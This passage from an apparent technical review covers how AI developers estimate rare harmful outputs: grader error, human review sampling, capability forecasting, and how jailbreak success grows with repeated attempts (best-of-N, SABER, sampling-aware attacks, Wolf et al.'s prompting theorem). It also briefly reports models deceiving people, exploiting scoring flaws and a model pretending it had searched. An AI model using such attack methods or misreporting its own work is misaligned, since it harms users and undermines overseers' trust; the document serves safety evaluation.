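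Timm and colleagues report the two error rates separately, which is more useful. Their reviewers labelled 600 answers to jailbreak attempts on four commercial models, and the automated grader matched 89% of the labels. It wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless answers, or 2.3% (95% interval 1.1% to 4.4%), and missed 58 of 246 harmful ones, or 23.6%. The miss rate ranged from 11% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology.

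The grader flagged two of the 100 answers from GPT-5.5, but the reviewers found no harmful answers. The uncorrected estimate for that model would be 2%, and correcting it with the overall error rates would give about −0.4%.

These error rates may not apply to other tests. For the two models that were often jailbroken, the sample contained roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers. If unflagged answers are more common in practice, both the false-positive rate and the sensitivity would be lower than reported. The 84 answers on which the grader and the first reviewer disagreed were also reviewed again, with both labels hidden. This changed 18 of the human labels and lowered the miss rate from 28.5% to the final 23.6%. Nobody rechecked the answers on which they had agreed, so the second review could only raise agreement.

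Graders did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, both directly and with four kinds of attack, and collected more than 6,000 human labels. They compared four graders on 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless, and on average the graders did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% for answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for answers from a larger Gemma model.

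Changing the cut-off would not have fixed this. When a grader called JailJudge scored answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a random harmful answer had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one, depending on the attack. Combining graders did not solve the problem either, because they often made the same mistakes.

But people labelled only answers that the StrongREJECT grader had already flagged. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so accuracy on all answers would be higher. Some disagreements may also reflect different definitions of harm. The audit shows that these graders are poor at telling real successes from false ones among suspicious-looking answers, which is what a test with thousands of attempts requires. It doesn't show that every grader is close to guessing under attack, and Timm and colleagues' results suggest that some do better.

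The variation between models and attacks is also a problem for the correction formula. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if the share of harmful answers differs between the calibration set and the test, as long as s and f stay the same. A new attack can change both s and f, so testers would need new human labels for it.

### Two-stage human review

A tester can avoid estimating s and f by having people check the grader's decisions. In the first stage, the grader divides all N answers into F flagged and U unflagged. In the second, people label a random sample from each group. If they find a share a of the flagged sample harmful and a share b of the unflagged sample, the estimate is:

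p = (F/N) × a + (U/N) × b

If the reviewers label correctly, this estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the grader is. A better grader only reduces the number of labels needed.

In the example with a million outputs, people could read all 1,009 flagged outputs and find the 9 that are harmful. At a minute each, this would take about 17 hours. Removing the false flags would also remove the noise that ruined the correction, and people would know that at least 9 of the million outputs were harmful.

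Setting an upper limit on the number of harmful outputs the grader missed takes far more reading. If people read 3,000 unflagged outputs and found none harmful, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be about 1,000 harmful outputs among the rest. To lower that limit to 10, people would have to read about 300,000 outputs and find none harmful, which would take about 5,000 hours.

Not checking unflagged outputs can be a serious mistake. In *Escaping Alignment*, people found 3 harmful answers among 96 that both graders had passed. If those 96 were a random sample of the unflagged answers, the graders missed from about 25,000 to more than 300,000 harmful answers out of 4 million.

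Prediction-powered inference, a related method, uses human labels on a random sample of the answers. It takes the grader's rate on the full set and adds the average difference between the human and automated labels in the sample (human minus automated). This can reduce the number of human labels needed when harm is common, but it works badly in the example. A random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain about one false flag on average and would almost never contain a harmful output. The estimate would be 1,009 per million with no false flags in the sample, 9 with one, and −991 with two.

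The correction formula has a similar limit. Lee and colleagues derive the range of true rates in which correcting an automated grader is more precise than using the same number of human labels directly. For a grader that is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless answers, that range is about 17% to 83%, even with unlimited automated labels.

Sampling more of the outputs that look risky can make better use of reviewers' time. Dobi and colleagues do this for posts, selecting each with a probability that depends on its number of views and a risk score from another model. They weight each post by the inverse of its probability of selection, so a post with ten times the usual chance counts one-tenth as much. A small constant in the formula gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of selection.

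At Pinterest, using the risk score raised the share of rule-breaking posts in the sample by 6 to 11 times. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, it made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Relying too heavily on the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the moderate setting, because a few unlikely selections had enormous weights. Harmful outputs that look safe to the scoring model could cause the same problem. Pinterest also has a language model do most of the labelling, which costs about 95% less than human review, and people check a random subsample. The weights correct for how the posts were chosen, but not for that model's labelling errors.

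Human reviewers make mistakes as well. In Timm and colleagues' study, two reviewers labelling the same answers agreed well but not perfectly (kappa = 0.80). If reviewers wrongly labelled one in 1,000 unflagged outputs as harmful, the two-stage estimate would rise by about 1,000 per million, as much as the original grader's false positives had added.

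## New capabilities and why old measurements do not carry over

It is risky for a developer to use measurements of how often its current model produces harmful outputs to estimate the rate for its next model. A seriously harmful answer requires the model both to comply with the request and to be able to fulfil it, and training can make a new model less likely to comply but more able to fulfil the request.

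### Compliance and ability

For a single prompt, the risk of a seriously harmful answer is the product of two probabilities.

P(seriously harmful answer) = P(model complies) × P(answer would work, if the model complies)

Here is an invented example for a request that is hard to fulfil.

| | Complies | Answer works, if it complies | Seriously harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
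| New model | 5% | 40% | 2% |

The new model refuses more often, but its risk is 100 times higher. A grader that counts every non-refusal as harmful measures only compliance, so it would report that the rate of harmful outputs fell from 20% to 5%.

A test that finds no working answers can't separate how often the model complies from how often its attempts work. If none of 3,000 answers work, the rule of three puts the product of these two rates below about 0.1%. The model might refuse nearly every time, or it might comply every time and fail. If it failed for lack of ability, the result is a poor guide to how often a more capable successor would produce working answers, even one that refuses just as often.

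Multiplying average compliance by average ability over many prompts can also give a wrong estimate of risk. Suppose a model always complies with half of the requests but can't fulfil them, and always refuses the other half, which it could fulfil. Both averages are 50%, so the estimated risk is 25%, but the true risk is zero.

Testers therefore try to measure a model's ability separately from its tendency to refuse. Guidelines from METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems, call for using a model that makes a reasonable attempt at the task and, if several versions exist, the one that performs best. Otherwise testers could mistake a refusal, or an attempt that falls short of what the model can do, for inability.

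Ability is also a matter of degree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a 2026 paper on reasoning, uses the rule of three to classify a model as incapable of a task when its success rate is below about 2.3%. A model just below that threshold would still succeed about once in 45 tries.

The measured rate also depends on how much is spent on each attempt. METR (2026) notes that comparing models at a fixed expenditure per attempt becomes less useful when scores keep rising at high expenditure. Further training can also draw out a model's latent abilities. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), this leads to large differences between models that used similar amounts of computation. So a measurement can become outdated even if no one trains a larger model.

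### The dispute over sudden jumps

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued that developers often cannot predict a larger model's abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Performance stays near chance as models grow, then rises well above it once they pass some size.

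Three-digit addition is a well-known case. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in a survey also called *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of size.)

Wei and colleagues also describe a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's later model PaLM, which had the same general design but was trained with several times more computation, scored above chance.

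In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all L of its tokens are correct, and each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a correct answer is then p^L, which can rise steeply even when p rises slowly.

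The same calculation applies to a task with 20 steps that all have to succeed.

| Success rate per step | Average number of successful steps | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14 | 0.70²⁰ = 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 0.90²⁰ = 12% |
| 0.97 | 19.4 | 0.97²⁰ = 54% |

The average number of successful steps rises by 39% from the top row to the bottom, while the success rate for the whole task rises almost 700-fold. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. The weakest model, with a success rate of 0.08%, has a 92% chance of failing every one of 100 trials, so it would probably appear unable to do the task.

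Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

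But partial credit can hide failures. Berti and colleagues point out that answering 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one token wrong, although the sum is off by 7,000. They also list tasks, including French-to-English translation, where performance jumped even under metrics that give partial credit. In one experiment they review, Du and colleagues trained models of three sizes and still found jumps on two exam benchmarks after switching to continuous scores.

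*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a third explanation. Training is partly random because a seed determines the model's starting values and the order of its data. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they don't see how much the results vary with the seed. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on addition problems of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit problems.

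At many sizes, the models split into a cluster that did well and a cluster that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained one model of each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on luck. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error.

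They found a similar split when they reset parts of a small Qwen language model's last layers and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near zero because they had not learned to give a valid choice, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. A larger model scored about 25% or higher every time.

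This experiment is weak evidence about dangerous abilities in the largest models, because it used small models and the split was mostly about answer format. But if large models behave similarly, even a perfect forecast could give only the probability that the next training run will produce the ability. A developer that can afford only one run would not know the outcome in advance.

Other recent studies give mixed evidence on whether capabilities appear abruptly. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analyzed thousands of public models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. That doesn't rule out jumps in individual models, since a curve fitted across thousands of models would smooth over jumps that occur at different sizes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that appear in several continuous measures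 at once.

The scoring argument therefore probably explains many of the reported jumps, but not all of them.

### Why a smooth trend can still surprise

Even if every jump came from all-or-nothing scoring, that scoring is often the right way to measure harm. A cyberattack that needs 20 steps to steal data steals nothing if it fails at the nineteenth. Partial credit would make the graph smoother, but the probability of a successful attack would still rise from 0.08% to 12% when the success rate per step goes from 70% to 90%.

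Forecasting the probability that a model completes a whole task from its success rate per step magnifies small errors. If a developer predicts a rate of 0.70 per step and the true rate is 0.75, the success rate for a 20-step task is 0.32%, about four times the predicted 0.08%. In a task of L steps, a 1% relative error in the rate per step becomes roughly an L% relative error in the result.

Small improvements in a model's success rate per step also let it complete longer tasks. At 99% per step, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of finishing one of 138 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point about long tasks in general, but also finds that the success rate per step doesn't stay constant and that models may correct their own mistakes. Estimates made by raising the success rate per step to the power of the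 number of steps could therefore be too high or too low.

Estimating success from individual steps works better when the steps are alike and easy to check. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the per-step success rate on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, by testing a random subset of the steps. The error rate stayed stable as the puzzle got longer. But the experimenters knew the correct move at every step, whereas a tester studying a new kind of attack may not even know how many steps it has.

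Another approach is to forecast performance from the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which usually falls smoothly as models grow. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), only 18 of 46 tasks improved smoothly and predictably. Performance on the others was noisy, jumped, showed no trend or got worse with scale. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that models with nearly identical loss can perform quite differently. Loss seems to track performance more closely when the training data stay the same, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), but new commercial models are often trained on new data.

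Google DeepMind is more optimistic in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It argues that general capabilities rarely jump, and that on most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. This gives some reassurance that a model won't suddenly become better at everything, but less reassurance about rare harms. A rise from 0.08% to 12% is only about 12 percentage points, but it multiplies the risk by about 150.

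### Splitting a dangerous task into milestones

A developer can also try to measure a small success probability before it becomes large. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues proposed two ways to do this for agents, which are models connected to software that lets them take actions such as running programs.

The milestone method divides a task into stages that the agent has to complete in order. Testers start the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and measure how often it completes that stage. They then multiply these success rates to estimate the probability that the agent completes the whole task.

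P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(last stage, given all earlier stages)

Suppose a task has four stages and the agent completes each 10% of the time, so it completes the task once in 10,000 attempts. Direct sampling would need about a million full attempts for a relative error of 10%. The milestone method would need about 3,600 attempts at each stage, or 14,400 in total, each shorter than a full attempt.

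The expert best-of-N method is for tasks where the agent gets stuck. At each step the model writes N possible continuations, and the software sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks the i-th continuation, the method multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

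Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They gave ten harmless tasks, such as debugging a program or solving a chain of puzzles, to agents built on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish to find the true success rate, then made 100 attempts at each milestone. For the expert method, they made three attempts per task, with 16 continuations at each step. These are the results for six of the tasks.

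| Task | Success in 100 full attempts | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debugging a program | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 67% | 14% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

The milestone method worked well when a full attempt counted as successful only if the agent completed every milestone in order. The true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for only one of the ten tasks. When a correct final answer was enough, the true rate was above the interval for seven of the ten. The agents had found routes to the answer that skipped milestones or completed them in a different order.

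Some of these misses were small. On the Collatz task, the agent succeeded in 76 of 100 attempts and the upper end of the interval was 75.3%, a difference well within sampling error. The scavenger hunt and freon results are too far off for sampling error to explain. A real attacker cares only about the final result, so the more lenient count is the relevant one, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

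The expert method did much worse, and its estimates had little relation to the true rates. Its main flaw is that it multiplies the estimate by at most 1/2 at every step, however easy the step is. The repeated doubling task has eight stages, so the estimate could be at most 0.4%, although the agent succeeded 96% of the time. Adding a trivial final step, such as printing a short message, would halve the estimate again. Højmark and colleagues left out failed expert attempts, which should have made the estimates higher, but every estimate was still too low.

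Nine of the ten tasks in the test had success rates of at least 25%, but the methods are meant for much rarer successes, where checking the methods would take far more attempts. The script task came closest to that range. Its milestone estimate was about 30 times too low, but that comparison is based on only three successes.

Højmark and colleagues recommended adapting other methods of rare-event simulation, which engineers and physicists use to study unlikely failures. Later work has also examined how to interpret an agent's failure at every milestone, a result Phuong and colleagues had reported for two early Gemini models on a four-stage task. From ten failures at each stage, they calculated an upper limit below one in 2,700 on the probability of success in a single full attempt. Forty failed full attempts would have given a limit of only about 9%. Most of the difference comes from assuming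 that the agent must pass all four stages and that their probabilities multiply.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask how many attempts an agent can make before that record no longer shows, at 97.5% confidence, that its total probability of success is below 1%. They count every try at a single stage as one attempt. The answer is at least 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

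An agent that loses its progress when it fails needs four successes in a row to complete a four-stage task, while one that keeps its progress needs only four in total. With a small success probability p per stage and B attempts, the probability of completing k stages is about Bpᵏ if progress is lost and (Bp)ᵏ/k! if it is saved. Saving progress therefore makes the risk grow much faster with the number of attempts.

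These limits also depend on two untested assumptions. The agent must have no other route to the goal, and its chance of passing a stage in real use must never exceed its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. The second assumption can fail when success at different stages has a shared cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent has found a trick that gets it through both stages of a task, and it can't pass either stage without the trick. Multiplying the pass rates for the two stages gives a success rate of 0.01%, but the true rate is 1%.

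Expert judgement can also fill the gap. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a prompt asking for an attacker's most plausible success rate at one step, given the hardest benchmark task the attacker's model can consistently solve. This can cover steps that are impractical to test, but the answer is a judgement rather than a measured frequency.

### Harms that nobody has listed

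Testers can use milestones and expert help only if they know which dangerous task to study, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a model can misbehave. Berti and colleagues review models that deceive people or exploit flaws in how their work is scored, and cases where training on a narrow task led to broad misbehaviour. A more specific example is "calculator hacking", in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer.

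Graders do not look for a new kind of harmful behaviour until someone has described it. Until then, their sensitivity to it is zero, so a report of zero cases would be meaningless, and the upper limit on the behaviour's rate is 100%, however many answers the tester samples.

As with untested kinds of prompt, testing the listed categories more thoroughly doesn't limit the risk from unlisted harms. If a developer limits the probability of each of ten known harms to one in a million, the probability that any of the ten occurs is at most ten in a million, but that limit doesn't cover harms outside the list.

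Open-ended review can help a little. If people read 3,000 randomly chosen outputs, looking for anything harmful, and find nothing, the combined rate of all the harms they would have recognised, including those not on any list, is below about 0.1%. This bound doesn't cover harms the readers would miss, such as a subtle error in code or a false claim about what the model did.

If the reviewers do find problems, they can estimate the probability that the next output will show a new kind of problem, using a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of outputs read. If 10,000 outputs contain twelve kinds of problem, five of them seen only once, the estimate is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. At a billion outputs a day, about 500,000 would have kinds of problem the reviewers had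 not seen.

Once someone has described a new kind of problem, the developer can build a grader for it and run the grader on stored outputs to estimate how common the problem was. But if the behaviour first appeared in the newest model, outputs from older models would contain no cases, so they couldn't be used to estimate its rate in the new model.

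## Jailbreaks and repeated attempts

Attackers choose prompts that they expect to make the model misbehave, whereas most people write prompts without considering this. If one prompt in a billion gets past a model's refusals, a random sample of prompts will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knows the wording can use it every time. The probability of a harmful output therefore has to be estimated as a function of the attacker's effort, not as a single number.

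An attacker also loses only a few seconds when a model refuses, and can try again unless the company blocks the account.

A rarely used jailbreak can also become common within days. Suppose a wording works half the time, but only its inventor uses it, so it makes up one prompt in a billion. It then adds 0.5 harmful outputs per billion prompts. If the inventor posts it online and its share grows to one prompt in 10,000, it adds 50,000 per billion.

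### Attack success rate at N

The usual measure of repeated attempts is the attack success rate at N, or ASR@N. This is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Each attempt consists of a prompt from the attacker, an answer from the model and a label from the grader. If θᵢ is the probability that one attempt on request i succeeds, and the attempts are independent, then:

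ASR@N = average over the requests of 1 − (1 − θᵢ)^N

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how this rate grows with repeated attempts. They sent up to 10,000 altered copies of each of 159 HarmBench requests to models that newer ones have since replaced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in the original wording. The share that got at least one harmful answer rose to 41% after 100 altered copies and 78% after 10,000. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share rose from 0% with the original wording to 50% after 10,000 altered copies.

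The growth roughly followed a power law, which is a curve that looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

−ln(ASR@N) = aN^(−b)

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left side was 0.89 at 100 attempts and 0.25 at 10,000, so b is about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore multiplies the left side by about 0.53. Extending the curve to 100,000 attempts gives a success rate of 88%.

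Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the final rate. The average error was 4.6 percentage points across text, image and audio prompts. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with high success rates.

Repetition alone explains only part of these results. After 500 attempts, altered text prompts had succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as the original wording had when sent repeatedly. But when the experimenters sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. Many of the successes therefore came from a combination of somewhat riskier wording and chance.

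### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

The chance that all N attempts at any one request fail, (1 − θᵢ)^N, shrinks exponentially, but success across requests follows a power law because some requests are more vulnerable than others. The most vulnerable requests succeed in the first few attempts, and those that remain are harder and harder to break.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this idea in a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the success probability θ follows a Beta distribution across requests, which is a flexible choice for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). The parameter α controls how many requests have a success probability near zero, and when α is below 1, the density is highest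 near zero.

To estimate α and β, the tester makes n attempts on each request and counts the successes. Under the Beta assumption, the probability of k successes is:

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β)/B(α, β)

Here B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula is the Beta–Binomial distribution. A program searches for the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. With this fit, a request with no successes in 100 attempts could still have a success probability of one in 1,000 or one in a million. Fitting a Beta distribution directly to the fractions k/n would treat that probability as zero.

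Averaging (1 − θ)^N over the Beta distribution then gives the share of requests that resist all N attempts.

1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N)/[Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)]

When N is large, Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α), which gives the method's main formula.

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the mean success probability is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. The table compares this distribution with a case where every request has the same 9.1% success probability.

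| Attempts per request | ASR@N under Beta(0.4, 4) | ASR@N if all requests are equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | nearly 100% |

At large N, each tenfold increase in attempts leaves 10^(−0.4), or 40%, of the remaining requests unbroken. Most of the requests that survive 1,000 attempts have success probabilities below about one in 1,000, and 12% of the requests in this distribution are that hard. A smaller α means more of these very hard requests and slower growth. (One passage in the paper has this backwards, but the formulas are clear.)

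The version of SABER that usually did best also uses the success rate the tester measured at n attempts. Dividing the formula for N attempts by the formula for n attempts cancels the factor that contains β.

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator. In the example, all 100 attempts fail for 26.4% of requests, so the forecast success rate after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.264 × 0.1^0.4, or 89%. If the tester had misjudged α as 0.3 or 0.5, the forecast would be 87% or 92%, respectively.

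A simpler method is to insert each request's observed fraction k/n into the formula for ASR@N. Any request with no successes in the first 100 attempts then has an estimated success rate of zero, however many more attempts are made. In the example, this method would give a forecast of 74% at 1,000 attempts, the same rate as at 100.

The anchored formula also gives the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. In the example, an attacker would need about 6,400 attempts per request to reach 95% and about 360,000 to reach 99%. Feng and colleagues tried this on three real cases, using 200 attempts per request to predict how many would be needed to reach 95%. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

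### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test combined three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two graders, again with 159 HarmBench requests. For each of the twelve combinations, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates. They then forecast success at 1,000 attempts from a random sample of 100.

The anchored estimator was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the simpler method by 12.04. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for the anchored estimator, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve rows of results. In discussing a separate chart, the paper gives errors of 1.8 and 9.4 for what appears to be the same setting. SABER is much more accurate than the simpler method by any of these figures.

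The average makes the task look easier than it is, because several attacks broke nearly every request and left little room for error. In the worst case, the forecast was 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%, so the predicted share of unbroken requests was 17.5%, about 1.5 times the true 11.4%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety estimate, and only two were too high.

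The Beta distribution fitted nine of the twelve combinations acceptably. One fit was borderline and two failed, and the borderline combination also had the largest forecast error. A Beta distribution implies that every request breaks eventually, so Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of requests never breaks and the success rate levels off at 1 − π. A small test can't measure π well, because a request with a success probability of one in 10,000 will usually fail 100 times in a row, just as an unbreakable one would. False positives from the grader create the opposite problem, making even an unbreakable request appear to break after enough attempts.

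*Escaping Alignment* disputes the power law more directly, since its success rates did not follow one cleanly. Others had reported a switch to exponential growth at large N, which the paper attributes to the limited number of requests in their tests. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the number of attempts is well beyond what that request needs, the share of requests still unbroken falls exponentially.

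How soon this happens depends on the distribution. With 159 requests drawn from Beta(0.4, 4), the hardest would typically have a success probability of about one in 1.6 million, so a test of 1,000 attempts would end long before the change. For one of Feng and colleagues' combinations, with a fitted α of 0.99 and β of 3.94, the hardest would have a probability of about one in 660. In that case, a power law fitted to a few hundred attempts could predict poorly at a few thousand.

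Spreading a fixed number of attempts over many requests helps make the estimate of α more precise. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, the estimate was most precise with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests. The fitted values describe only the set of requests, attack, model and grader used. Feng and colleagues did not test the most expensive frontier models. Forecasting the risk of prompts outside the test set requires other methods.

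### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

An attack that does better on the first attempt can do worse over many. For two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted distributions give one-attempt success rates of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for Best-of-N. By 15 attempts, Best-of-N was ahead, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM worked often on some requests and almost never on others, so further attempts helped it less.

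Rankings of models can change too. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) tested five existing attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. Such attacks typically use most of their computation to improve a prompt and are then judged on a single greedy answer. The study kept the prompts but sampled many answers. These are the success rates for the most effective of the five attacks.

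| Model | One answer | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, with deeper safety training | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B, with a defence called circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when the models are judged on one answer, but less safe when they are judged on 50. The deeper safety training looks nearly as good as circuit breakers when judged on one answer, but far worse when judged on 50.

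One step of improving a prompt took as much computation as sampling 35 to 392 answers, depending on the attack. Shifting some computation from improving prompts to sampling answers raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points without increasing total computation.

For most of the attacks, later prompts were hardly better than the first. Much of the attacks' apparent progress came from sampling more answers. Even the most effective attack mainly reduced refusals and did little to make the remaining answers more harmful. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that an attack has found especially good prompts, unless the comparison holds the number of answers fixed.

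These models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the exact gains may not carry over to larger ones. But answers to the same prompt often vary in other experiments too. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared ten answers to each jailbreak prompt. For most prompts, all ten answers got the same harm score, but for nearly one in five, at least one answer got the lowest possible score and at least one got the highest.

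### Whether any behaviour can be prompted out

Repeated attempts exploit whatever probability of harm a prompt already has. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue that the right prompt can make even very unlikely bad behaviour dominant. They prove that, under certain assumptions, if a model contains a badly behaved component, however small, some prompt will make the whole model behave like that component.

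The proof writes the model's probability for any text as a mixture.

P(text) = w × P_bad(text) + (1 − w) × P_good(text)

The weight w is the bad component's share before the model receives a prompt. (The paper calls it α, but it is unrelated to the α in SABER.) One can picture the components as the styles of different sources in the training data, such as a polite encyclopedia and an abusive forum.

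Such a mixture always exists, but the theorem needs two more assumptions. The first is that the bad component behaves badly on average after every possible prompt. The second is that the two components stay distinguishable, however long the text already is. This means that in text drawn from the bad component, each new sentence must on average be more probable under that component than under the good one. The average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities must be at least some amount d.

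The result then follows from Bayes' rule, because the prompt is evidence about which component the text comes from. Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies the odds of that component by roughly e^d. The odds therefore grow exponentially with prompt length, so the length required grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

number of sentences = (1/d) × [ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and ε is how far the model's average score may stay above the limit assumed for the bad component. With d = 5 and ε = 0.1, reducing the bad component's weight from one in a million to one in a trillion increases the required prompt length only from 3.5 sentences to 6.3.

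Some common defences lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't make the attack impossible. If the company places an instruction to behave well before the conversation, the extra length needed is roughly proportional to the length of that instruction. In a conversation, the model's polite refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker needs more text in total. Sampling n answers and showing only the best-behaved one adds only ln(n)/d sentences to the prompt.

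Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 chat, a 13-billion-parameter model. Nobody can extract a model's real components, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. For a behaviour they call agreeableness, the estimated values predicted that about three sentences would be enough to change the model's behaviour, and it changed at around that length. They also found that d was about five times smaller in a version without safety training. From this, they conjecture that safety training could make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

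The theorem is narrower than the popular claim that prompting can elicit any behaviour with a nonzero probability. It requires the model to have a component that misbehaves after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest of the model. With ordinary sampling, a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, including harmful ones, but this doesn't guarantee that such a component exists. Whether a particular dangerous behaviour meets these conditions is an empirical question, and the experiments covered agreeableness and anti-immigration views.

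The guarantee also applies to the next sentence. A model can be rude in one sentence, but working instructions for a difficult task may take pages of correct detail. Wolf and colleagues point out that the theory could score paragraphs instead, with different values of w and d. Even then, a component that generates answers to dangerous requests without the necessary knowledge would only produce faulty instructions.

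Another objection is that a prompt can exist without anyone being able to find it. Wolf and colleagues reply that their stand-in produced effective prompts even though it was not the true component. But they made the stand-in by training a copy of the model, which an attacker can't do when the model's parameters are secret. Finally, the theorem applies to a fixed model on its own, so it doesn't cover systems that limit prompt length strictly or use a separate filter to block suspicious prompts or harmful answers.

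The theorem is a reason to distrust any claim about the worst prompt based on a low average. It doesn't give the probability that an attacker will find such a prompt, or how long the search would take.

### Attackers who learn from failure

A SABER forecast assumes that the thousandth attempt on a request has the same chance of success as the first. But an attacker can read the refusals and change the next prompt accordingly. If pₜ is the chance of success on attempt t given that all earlier attempts failed, then:

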